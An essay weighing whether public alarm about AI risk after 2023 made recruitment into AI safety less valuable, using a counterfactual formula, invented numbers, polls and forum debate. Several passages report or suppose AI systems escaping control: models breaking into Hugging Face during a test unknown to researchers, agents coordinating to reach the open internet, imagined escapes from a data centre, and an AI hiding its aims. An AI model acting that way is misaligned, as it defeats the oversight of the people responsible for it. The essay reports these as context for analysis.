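# Did mainstream attention to AI risk after 2023 make outreach less valuable?

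## What changed in 2023, and what was outreach doing before?

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, in research, policy or support roles. Their central fear is that humans will lose control of AI systems. Engineers train a modern AI system towards a goal they can measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the measurable goal may differ from the one they have in mind. For example, YouTube's engineers trained a recommender to maximise engagement, and it ended up recommending increasingly extreme videos. The argument is that if a system with the same mismatch could plan better than the people in charge of it, humanity could lose control of its future or die out. Many experts think this unlikely, and some think it absurd. Whether the argument is right is a separate question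 from whether recruiting people to work on the problem achieves anything.

Outreach is deliberate effort to bring people into that field. It includes university groups, introductory courses, career advice, conferences, paid fellowships and writing. Funders often speak of capacity-building, a wider term that also covers training and supporting people who have already joined. First-contact outreach, such as a free book or a talk for first-year students, mainly makes people aware that the risk or the field exists. Transition programmes, such as mentored research fellowships, help people who are already interested start working in the field.

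The value of outreach depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the water company is about to cut off your street for a day, and a neighbour knocks to warn you. The warning gives you time to store water if you didn't know, but it changes nothing if you had already read the company's leaflet. Its counterfactual value is how much better your day goes than it would have without the warning. That value falls as more leaflets go out, even though the neighbour gives the same warning.

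### The position in 2022

In 2022, organisers of university AI safety groups justified their work by arguing that very few students, even among those interested in AI, had heard of AI safety, and that fewer still had considered how they might work on it. They had no survey to support this, but their count of groups is consistent with it. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, had more than 80 university groups worldwide. The organisers first counted only 16 groups that ran significant activities on AI safety, and by November there were still only about 30.

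The usual activity was a reading group. In January 2021 Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, drew up a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) Participants did two and a half hours of reading and exercises each week, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. The course began with an introduction to machine learning, then covered the case for existential risk, and ended with careers in the field. At Georgia Tech 33 people took it between February and April 2022. About 30 of them had no previous contact with the university's effective altruism group, and by the organisers' account about 15 finished the course planning to work in AI safety. Oxford's group enrolled about 60. At Imperial College, students gave away more than a hundred books and ran a weekly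 discussion of papers for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students.

Fifteen out of 33 is a striking result for a semester of evening meetings, but it counts students' plans rather than jobs they took, and the organisers had no comparison group of similar students who hadn't taken the course. Some recruits had already come across the subject through effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or Robert Miles's YouTube channel. Georgia Tech's organisers thought this familiarity was one reason people signed up, which makes it hard to credit the course with the whole result.

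At the time, organisers were advised to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity to appear more mainstream. At Georgia Tech, they led with cutting-edge deep learning research and a free book, and students who came for those then encountered the argument about catastrophe during the course. The same groups also tried to give members the skills to contribute, for example by replicating papers or studying a machine learning course together. A single student group could therefore introduce people to AI risk and do some of the work of a transition programme, so its results do not show which part mattered.

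Outreach in those years was aimed at likely recruits and hardly at all at the general public. In 2023 a long-time LessWrong reader asked, in a thread called *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, why nobody had prepared to explain the danger to everyone else. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) One reply said the community had been tiny until the year before and had few people to spare. The organiser of a volunteer information site was more critical, recalling that the field's thinkers had little faith in wider public debate and sometimes actively discouraged people from trying broad outreach. Another commenter, who spoke for the projects of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had seen a flood of interest coming in 2022 and had cut back his technical work to write introductions. He complained that the only way to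 become an expert on existential risk from AI was to live in Berkeley, which others thought was a mild exaggeration.

The questioner had read LessWrong for at least ten years and knew about alignment work, but stayed out of it because they believed top people were already working on it and a newcomer had nothing to add. This is only one case, but it suggests that even before 2023, ignorance was not the only thing that kept people out.

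### The attention of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government hosted ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety.

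The press covered AI risk eagerly. TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its June cover, which Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* later recalled with disapproval. On 8 June, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched the news database Nexis for "existential risk" together with AI and found more than 2,000 articles. Even Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of the AI risk movement's fortunes, said existential risk from AI had moved from the fringe to the mainstream.

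News coverage of AI can ignore its risks, or discuss them without mentioning extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles on AI, classified each article by the kind of risk it argued about. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, but most made no core argument about risk. Articles on short-term risks, such as racial bias in the facial recognition that police use, increased most steeply. Articles on long-term risk, including one that accused the leading companies of playing Russian roulette, increased more modestly. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Canadian researchers who found that journalists treated AI mainly as business news and included very few critical voices.

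Search data from the first months point the same way. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years. Its author could not tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had contributed to the increase, and judged AI alignment about as obscure a topic as the colonisation of the moon. The comparison came too early to capture any effect of the open letters, but it does show that hundreds of millions of people could hear about ChatGPT without many of them searching for AI alignment.

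### Ebb and return

Journalists mostly agree that attention to AI risk ebbed in the middle years, but that account rests largely on their impressions, and the few available measurements cover different countries and search terms. More than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter, and "then: we moved on", as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy put it in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026). Techdirt dates a backlash to 2024. A Bloomberg analysis, carried in Greek by Insider.gr in September 2026, judged that the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while most of the attention went to AI's economic promise and risks.

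Even after this ebb, attention did not fall back to its 2022 level. Google Trends data showed interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" growing steadily in 2025, interrupted by an unusually high plateau from early June to the start of August that LessWrong users struggled to explain. New works on existential risk also appeared that year, notably the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October the Fox News columnist Kurtz (2025) asked in *Apocalypse Now?* why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI". In December a sceptic, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thought the resurgence of existential-risk claims large enough to need a rebuttal. Three months later, other writers were wondering where the subject had gone. Both groups were probably right about their own part of the press.

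In late July 2026, OpenAI revealed that during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI and the research group METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among the outlets that covered that week's warnings, including a current Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of a more than one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

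The reaction went well beyond the usual audience. *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that the subject came up at a Miami Bible study, on late-night television and beside a school hockey pitch in New Jersey, where two parents approached a congressman. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who stopped walking on her way home from the school run as she scrolled through the warnings. The scare reached Europe too, and Kommersant's round-up of the foreign press quoted anxious or sardonic commentary from Hamburg and London. By then, 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a "moderate risk" of extinction, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

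Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold that week and set a record for the page, according to the Hindustan Times article. The page existed throughout 2023, so its September peak must have exceeded any that followed the open letters. Google searches for "will AI kill us all" grew by over 5,000 per cent in September from the month before, as Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reported, but this figure deserves less weight because, without a starting volume, it could describe very few people. The Independent article also draws on a report from the maker of a learning app and mentions a boom in searches for water purification tablets.

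Alarm inside the field grew through the autumn, regardless of public attention. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already moving, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the midterm elections dominated the news when the report came out. Public interest in AI risk was at a record but still modest compared with interest in other topics people look up. AI was not among the year's ten most-read articles on English Wikipedia, which Infobae's *Wikipedia revela cuáles fueron los 10 artículos más leídos en 2026* (2026) listed in December. The World Cup article drew 40.5 million views, and the tenth-placed article, on an Indian spy film, drew 17.6 million. A brief surge can put an article on that list, since the actress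 Hayden Panettiere's biography got more than half of its 18.8 million views in a single day after her death in August.

People did not all learn about AI risk at the same time. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in September 2026 that "the message never broke containment until now". But in the 2023 LessWrong thread, another commenter had already declared a kind of victory because existential risk had become a semi-respectable concern, especially among top AI researchers and laboratories. The two were probably thinking of different audiences. Specialists and the students around them matter more for recruitment than the general public does, and the specialists heard first, so 2023 is the more important date for recruitment even though the audience was larger in 2026.

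### Two claims about outreach

One view is that all this made outreach much less valuable. Before 2023, a gifted student who would have cared about AI risk could easily never hear of it, so a reading group or a free book could change their career. Now newspapers, governments and the heads of AI companies publicize it for free. The people best suited to the work also follow AI most closely, and they can find the courses and job listings themselves. Their found-anyway probability, the chance that they would have entered the field without outreach, has gone up, so outreach to them changes less than it used to.

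The opposing view is that mass attention made good outreach more valuable. Reading that AI might kill everyone doesn't teach a person which problems are open, which skills the field lacks or which popular plans might do harm. As more such people arrive, there is more to gain from influencing what they work on and how well they do it. In June 2023, some in the field were already arguing for helping new actors.

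Both claims could be true of different activities, since the first is about whether people come to the field and the second is about what they do once they arrive. The first is true only if the right people took in the argument, more of them then tried to enter the field, and those whom outreach reached would have come anyway. Surveys, application figures and career histories provide evidence on each of these conditions. The second depends on whether advice and training change what newcomers go on to do.

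## How could public attention raise or lower the value of outreach?

Public attention may have changed both how many people would enter the field without outreach and how much outreach improves their work. A short formula helps to work out when the two changes cancel out.

### A formula for the value of outreach

Let N be the number of people whom a piece of outreach reaches. Each of them has some chance, p1, of entering the AI safety field with the outreach, and some chance, p0, of entering it without. (This p0 is the found-anyway probability.) Let v1 be the average usefulness of an entrant if the outreach happens, and v0 the average usefulness of an entrant if it doesn't. With the outreach, N·p1 people enter and contribute N·p1·v1 between them. Without it, N·p0 people enter and contribute N·p0·v0. The counterfactual value of the outreach is the difference:

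Value = N(p1·v1 − p0·v0)

Usefulness can be measured in any unit that can be added up across people, such as years of research adjusted for quality. The reduction in the chance of a catastrophe is closer to what people in the field care about, but using it also requires guessing how much a year of research reduces that chance. Whatever the unit, v1 and v0 should already account for competition for limited places, since a recruit who takes a job from an equally good candidate adds little.

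Adding and subtracting p0·v1 inside the brackets splits the value into two parts:

Value = N[(p1 − p0)·v1 + p0·(v1 − v0)]

The part with (p1 − p0) is recruitment, the number of people who would otherwise have stayed out multiplied by how useful they become. The part with (v1 − v0) is guidance, the number of people who would have come anyway multiplied by how much more useful the outreach makes them. A reading group adds to recruitment if it persuades a physicist to change career, and to guidance if it persuades a committed programmer not to repeat work that someone else has finished.

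When p0 is tiny, even good guidance is worth little because hardly anyone is coming who could use it. As p0 rises, more newcomers can use the guidance, so its value grows.

However, the same rise in p0 shrinks the recruitment part by more than it increases the guidance part. Each additional person who would have come anyway subtracts v1 from recruitment and adds only v1 − v0 to guidance, because outreach is now responsible only for the improvement in what that person does, rather than all of it. The total therefore falls by v0, so if attention raises p0 and changes nothing else, outreach loses value whenever v0 is positive.

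So even if more newcomers need guidance, attention made outreach more valuable only if it also raised p1, increased N, widened the gap between v1 and v0, or brought in people who do harm when left to themselves, which would make v0 negative.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up and serve only to show how the factors interact. A programme reaches 10,000 people. An entrant it helped is worth 1 unit, and an entrant who arrives without its help is worth 0.7.

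| | p1 | p0 | Enter with outreach | Enter without it | Recruitment | Guidance | Total value | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attention | 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 3 | 93 | 90% |
| Attention raises p0 alone | 1% | 0.8% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 24 | 44 | 20% |
| Attention mostly replaces outreach | 1.2% | 0.8% | 120 | 80 | 40 | 24 | 64 | 33% |
| Attention makes people more receptive | 3% | 1.5% | 300 | 150 | 150 | 45 | 195 | 50% |

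When p0 rises alone, guidance becomes eight times as valuable, but the programme still loses more than half its value. The programme's value is slightly higher in the next row, because the news and the programme together win over a few people whom neither would have won over alone. In the last row, the public has become more willing to listen. More people come on their own, but many more come when someone invites and helps them, so the programme's value roughly doubles.

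With N, v1 and v0 fixed, the total rises only if p1 rises by more than v0/v1, here 0.7, times the rise in p0. In the replacement case, p0 rose by 0.7 percentage points, so the threshold for p1 was 0.49 points. The total fell because p1 rose by only 0.2. In the receptive case, p0 rose by 1.4 points, so the threshold was 0.98, and the total rose because p1 increased by 2.

The last column gives the counterfactual share, the fraction of entrants who would not have come without the outreach. It falls from 90 per cent to 33 per cent in one case and to 50 per cent in the other. A funder who tracked only that share would conclude that both programmes had declined, and might close the one that had doubled in value. A falling share means that a larger fraction of entrants would have come anyway, but the outreach isn't necessarily worth less, because the share leaves out how many entrants there are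 and how the quality of their work changes.

A wider gap in usefulness could also restore the programme's value, but small improvements in advice wouldn't widen it enough. If only p0 rises, v0 would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.09 to bring the value back to 93, which means people who arrived without help would be nearly useless. Alternatively, v1 would have to rise from 1 to 1.49, which means the programme would have to make every entrant about 50% more useful than before.

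If v0 is negative, a higher p0 makes the programme more valuable, because there is more harm to prevent. A well-meaning newcomer might make dangerous systems easier to deploy, or run a campaign so clumsy that officials stop listening to anyone else. Suppose the average unguided entrant did harm worth 0.5 units. Raising p0 from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent would then increase the programme's value from 105 to 140. A few harmful entrants among many useful ones would not have this effect, since they would lower v0 without making it negative.

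The formula also doesn't fully separate recruitment from guidance, because v1 and v0 are averages that depend on who enters as well as on what they are taught. Suppose the ten people who would have come anyway are exceptionally able and worth 2 units each, with or without the programme, while the ninety it recruits are worth 1 each. The programme harms nobody, and the formula correctly gives its total value as 90. But the average entrant is worth 1.1 with the programme and 2 without it, so the formula gives a guidance part of minus 9. Measuring guidance properly would require comparing the same kind of person with and without help.

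### Awareness and inclination

Whether attention replaces outreach or helps it depends on what each supplies. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, distinguished publicity, which makes a movement more widely known, from advocacy, which makes people think better of it. He suggested that a movement worried about provoking hostility might do well to put advocacy first. Effective altruists turned this into a rule of thumb for their own growth. According to the forum entry *Movement building*, a potential member must both know what the movement is and view it favourably, and a lack of either can hold growth back.

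Front-page coverage of extinction risk from AI makes many people aware of the concern, but it is much less certain whether it makes them inclined to share it. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews recalls going to an effective altruism conference in 2015, when he was a journalist, and talking to several people who would later become leading figures in the field. He came away so unconvinced that he wrote an article criticising the movement's interest in AI. No amount of first-contact outreach would have helped, since he had already had the best available. He now thinks he was wrong, partly because of the progress of the technology itself.

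The difference is clearer if you treat entry as two steps, becoming aware of the field and then deciding to join. In the invented example, 10 per cent of the 10,000 people have heard of the field and 1 per cent of those join, which gives the original p0 of 0.1 per cent. A free book that makes everyone aware raises the chance of joining to 1 per cent and is worth 93, as before. If newspapers have already made 80 per cent aware, the book can inform only the remaining fifth, and its value falls to 44.

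Public attention would raise the value of a course that tells nobody anything new but triples the chance that an aware person joins. Before the attention, the course produces 30 entrants where there would have been 10, and it is worth 23. Afterwards, it produces 240 where there would have been 80, and it is worth 184. Its value rises eightfold, while the value of the book halves. Real programmes both inform people and make aware people more likely to join, as the student groups of 2022 did, so their value could rise or fall. The course would also need enough teachers and places for eight times as many suitable people, which would be hard for a student group to provide.

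Attention can also reduce inclination. People who hear warnings years before any disaster may feel that they have heard it all before. A student who first hears about AI risk as a partisan quarrel or a marketing trick may be harder to interest than one who has never heard of it. In that case, p1 and p0 could both fall even as awareness rises.

Public attention can also change N. If alarm about AI doubles attendance at a lecture, its value also doubles, provided the other terms stay fixed. But a larger audience usually contains more people who came out of curiosity, so p1 may fall as N rises. In that case, multiplying last year's success rate by this year's attendance would overstate the gain.

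### How useful is one more person?

The formula takes v1 and v0 as given, but attention could lower both by making the field bigger. The first few people to work on a problem usually take its most promising parts, so each later arrival adds less. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argued that the field's chance of averting disaster with 500 people is probably much more than half its chance with 1,000. Another commenter found the point nitpicky because the field did not then have that many researchers, but it matters more if attention makes the field grow quickly. In the receptive case above, halving everyone's usefulness would reduce the programme's value from 195 to about 98, barely more than before the attention.

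Attention could also make new entrants to the field more useful. A policy adviser achieves more once ministers want to hear about AI risk, and a researcher achieves more once somebody will pay for the experiments. Attention might therefore make some entrants more useful and others less useful, depending on the work they do.

People also disagree about how far v0 falls short of v1. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that researchers outside the effective altruism movement have done much of the useful work. One commenter gave perhaps a 30 per cent weight to its being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that alignment needs focused attention and that people who are trying to do something else will not help much with the core problems. If the commenter is right, the gap could be large for academics who drift into the subject from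 neighbouring fields. It needn't be large for someone who reads a frightening article and decides to work on preventing extinction, because that person is already trying to solve the right problem.

Outreach can also bring people into the field earlier. If a student starts in 2025 because of a reading group instead of finding the field in 2027, the group has added two years of work, even though the student would have joined anyway. Public attention reduces this benefit if it helps people find the field sooner on their own. The added years matter more if the dangerous period is close.

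### Does extra effort replace effort that would have come anyway?

The substitution described so far happens one person at a time, when someone reads a newspaper instead of a leaflet. It might also happen on a larger scale, because companies and governments respond to danger too. One argument for this, about safety work, rests on two equilibria, which are levels that effort tends to return to when something pushes it away.

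AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, since a model that causes harm hurts the brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company will therefore keep funding safety work until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a charity pays for some of the work the company was going to fund, the company spends less on safety, and the total amount of safety work stays about the same. Similarly, a person who takes a safety job that the company would have filled with someone else contributes close to nothing unless they do the job better, perhaps by refusing to hide a problem, or do something that the company has no commercial reason to want.

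The other equilibrium concerns awareness of risk. Warning signs, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, make companies, governments and the public take the danger more seriously. They put more effort into safety, which leads to fewer warning signs, so people relax and the effort falls back. This process resembles a slow, jerky thermostat. If you bring your own heater into the room, the boiler does less and the temperature stays much the same. Likewise, paying for work that prevents warning signs may mostly replace effort that those signs would have prompted from others.

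This thermostat effect depends on what people can see. An AI system that hid its aims would produce few warning signs, so effort would settle at a level that looked adequate but was too low. The argument also mostly doesn't apply to work that doesn't change the visible signs, such as research into verifying an international treaty or more ambitious approaches to alignment.

Applying any of this to recruitment is an inference. The commercial equilibrium carries over fairly well, but it bears more on how useful a recruit's work is than on p0, the chance that they would have entered the field anyway. A reading group might persuade someone who would certainly have become an accountant. If that person then takes a job training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and the company would have hired somebody equally good, the world gains very little. Surveys that ask people whether they would have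 entered the field anyway cannot detect whether someone equally good would have filled their job.

The thermostat analogy fits recruiting less well. A scare probably raises p0 for a while, as students become curious and employers open new posts. But recruiting a student removes no warning signs until the student's work prevents a failure, perhaps years later, so this year's recruits can hardly reduce the number of people who enter the field on their own next year. Because training takes time, a government that decides to hire a hundred specialists after an incident can only hire people who already know the subject. Outreach when public attention is low may therefore determine how well anyone can respond to an incident.

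Attention to AI risk fell and then returned after 2023, which loosely fits the thermostat model, but this is only one cycle. Attention may have fallen because the press lost interest, and nothing suggests that it fell because better safety work removed the warning signs.

### Would society have responded anyway?

A broader claim is that people would have taken AI risk seriously even if nobody in the field had tried to persuade them. Barnett (2023), then a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, argued for something close to this in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023. He thought that year's events had disproved an assumption he saw in many stories about AI catastrophe, that "an inattentive humanity" does nothing serious until it is too late. He pointed to the pause letter, the statement on extinction, the summit at Bletchley Park, a hearing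 in Congress and President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before. All of this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. The timing suggested to him that impressive language models had prompted the response, rather than any special push by effective altruists.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he still saw work for the field to do, but asked it to raise its bar for which problems deserved special attention and to leave alone those that others would solve by default. He expected substantial regulation whether or not the field pushed for it, so he cared more about making the rules good than about getting them passed. As a warning, he cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from getting round digital locks and may have discouraged research in cryptography. This is the guidance argument applied to laws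 instead of people. If something is coming anyway, the gain comes from improving it, especially when it would otherwise do damage.

Part of the disagreement was about how people react to alarming events, and there is now some evidence on this. Barnett quoted an earlier forecast in which Marius Hobbhahn imagined AI systems hacking a computing cluster and trying to escape a data centre, and people forgetting the news as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people would react more strongly, because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grew more powerful every year. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in at the end of July 2026, public alarm was greater in September than at first. This supports Schubert's view, although a resignation and several further disclosures kept the story in the news, and a few months can't show how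 long the concern will last.

One objection is that people worked to bring about the response of 2023. On LessWrong, a commenter replying to *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* protested that these policies "did not 'just happen'", since people in and around the AI safety field had put a huge amount of effort into them. The commenter drew almost the opposite lesson from that of the post, that such efforts work and the field should do more. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ulrik Horn cited a ranking that placed two institutes linked to the movement above the far better-known Chatham House on AI. Siebe Rozendal distrusted the ranking but agreed with Horn's point. He thought years of groundwork had made it easy for eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to read the arguments and speak openly about their concerns.

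Another commenter on LessWrong suggested looking at places where worry about existential risk had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to examine their training data and test their models for bad outputs. The European Union drafted its AI Act before many people had heard of existential risk from AI. But some key provisions of Biden's order seemed to come directly from people worried about catastrophe, and without them the order might have looked more like the administration's earlier document on AI and civil rights. On this evidence, governments would have regulated AI anyway, but they would have paid less attention to the dangers the field cares most about.

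The comparison is useful but rough, because no country shows clearly what happens when nobody warns about AI risk. The Chinese rules did not focus on catastrophic risks, which supports the idea that the field influenced the content of the American order. But another commenter quoted a 2018 Chinese white paper that already called for regulating AI systems that might threaten humans, so the concern was not entirely absent in China.

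Barnett also relied too readily on announcements as a sign of what governments would do. In a reply to him, Harrison Durland asked how often such political talk leads to action. He feared that governments would delay or weaken their measures and then move on to the next crisis. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The argument resumed that winter under another of his posts, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023). Karthik Tadepalli asked what would follow if the movement's activities were a key reason for the countermeasures Barnett expected. The movement's arguments would then be a "victim" of their own success, and the countermeasures would be a poor reason to dismiss the work that produced them. Barnett thought it quite unlikely that the movement played so large a role. He thought it contributed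 at the margin, and that people would eventually have acted without it. With some reservations, he compared the case to spacecraft safety, which may matter enormously one day but is unlikely to be neglected by society.

"Eventually" could mean years later. If society would have reached the same point five years later without the early work, that work gained five years, and those years might be important. Barnett's claim is also about what governments and companies do, and a government response need not bring anyone into the field. Such a response raises p0 only if it creates jobs, courses or curiosity among people who could do the work.

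When a commenter on LessWrong objected that Barnett's forecasts didn't cover a world without the field's intervention, Barnett answered that such a forecast would be nearly worthless, because the field was certain to intervene. He is right for an organiser deciding whether to run one more reading group. That organiser needs to know what happens if this group alone disappears and everyone else carries on, regardless of whether newspapers or other reading groups have raised p0. But the cause matters to a funder who pays for most of the outreach. If people now find the field without any particular programme largely because of the other programmes, each one can look dispensable when assessed separately, even though closing them all would bring p0 back down.

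## How much did people learn about AI risk?

A person can know about AI risk in at least four senses. They may have heard that AI could be dangerous. They may know the argument that a capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe by taking control away from people. They may know that there is a field working to prevent this. Or they may know how to join that field, including which skills it needs, where to learn them and who is hiring.

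People don't have to pass through these states in order. A programmer might see a safety job at an AI company before learning the argument behind it. But someone who has only heard that AI could be dangerous is far from applying for anything. Readers can learn about the danger from a headline, whereas the better reading groups of 2022 spent a semester on the argument, the field and the careers in it. Public attention therefore replaces outreach as a source of information only to the extent that people reach the later states without help. In the invented example of the free book, newspapers had made 80 per cent of people aware of the field. Some figures in real polls are nearly that high, but they are about the danger rather than the field.

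### The public

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 76 per cent said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and 5 per cent said they had heard nothing at all. But what they heard could have been about homework help or share prices rather than risk. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, asked about more relevant news. In it, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some probably exaggerated, since few people like to tell a pollster that they missed the news, and the poll took place during that month's alarm.

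Most polls ask what people fear instead of what they have heard. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters polled by YouGov agreed with the May statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The institute commissioned the poll and campaigns for regulation, so it had an interest in a high number, though it also admitted that voters cared less about AI than about other political topics. Agreement with the same sentence was lower elsewhere, at 48 per cent in a British poll by Public First, a research company, and from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea in a UK government survey of several countries.

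Polls taken during the alarm of September 2026 found widespread concern about human extinction from AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 US adults late that month, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll of 2,064 people, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of extinction: 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Just over three months earlier, only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters had thought human extinction from AI likely, as reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Much of the difference may come from the wording rather than a surge in concern, because somebody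 who thinks extinction unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" about it.

Surveys that repeat the same question are a better guide to change. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and Gallup (2026) has asked whether AI does more harm than good.

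| Share of US adults (%) | Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46 | 36 | 37 in March, 43 in June | 61 of liberals, 44 of conservatives |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. It has hardly changed since, although press attention to AI risk fell and then rose again. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, took place in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. However, Pew's question covers every worry that people have about AI in daily life, including jobs, so the rise doesn't show that the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe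 spread in 2023.

Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell and then partly recovered. In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults in YouGov's poll were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported that the share had fallen to 36 per cent by the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) found that it had risen to 43 per cent by June 2025. The newest figures, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show a political split that didn't exist in 2023, when 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned.

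### Why agreement in a poll isn't knowledge

Answers to YouGov's question more plausibly reflect people's mood and, lately, their politics than what they know about AI risk. If the question measured knowledge, about a tenth of Americans would have had to forget something they knew between 2023 and 2024, and conservatives would have learned nothing from three years of open letters, summits and rogue AI agents.

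A respondent who has never considered extinction can also hear of the possibility for the first time from the pollster, find it reasonable and agree. Something similar happened when Public First asked about biological weapons made with the help of AI. Relatively few respondents already knew of the risk, but they rated it highly dangerous once the pollsters told them about it.

People who agree that AI threatens human survival may fear different things. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month. Someone who fears a dictator with AI weapons can sincerely agree that AI threatens human survival without having heard the argument about systems that pursue the wrong goals. That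 person might still make a good recruit, but an organiser would have to explain most of what the field works on.

People who express this fear also don't always attach much weight to it. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. An overview of American polls by AI Impacts puts the share who call AI the single most important political issue below 1 per cent. Some of these voters may think politics can't help, but people convinced that humanity would probably die out would surely rank the cause higher. Their belief may be too weak to make them change careers.

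People who say they know more about AI are somewhat more worried. In the 2024 poll described by MarketingProfs, 49 per cent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, against 36 per cent overall. But in a later YouGov survey, 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, against 41 per cent of everyone. Although the question was broader, such a small difference gives little reason to think that the people recruiters most want to reach had taken in far more of the argument than the general public had.

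### Students

Students matter more to recruiters than voters do, but there is less evidence about them. In April 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association sent a survey to every undergraduate at the college. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 273 responses that passed a reading comprehension check. About 40 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a statement YouGov had put to voters in the same words the year before.

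*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later paper about an event at Harvard, compares the two results. It warns that the populations, dates and settings differ, which limits what anyone can conclude from the 30-point gap. But the comparison is another reason not to treat agreement as a test of knowledge. If it were one, Harvard undergraduates would appear to know much less about AI risk than the average American voter, which is hard to believe. They may have been readier to disagree with a statement that sounds responsible, or to choose "neutral", which the Harvard survey allowed.

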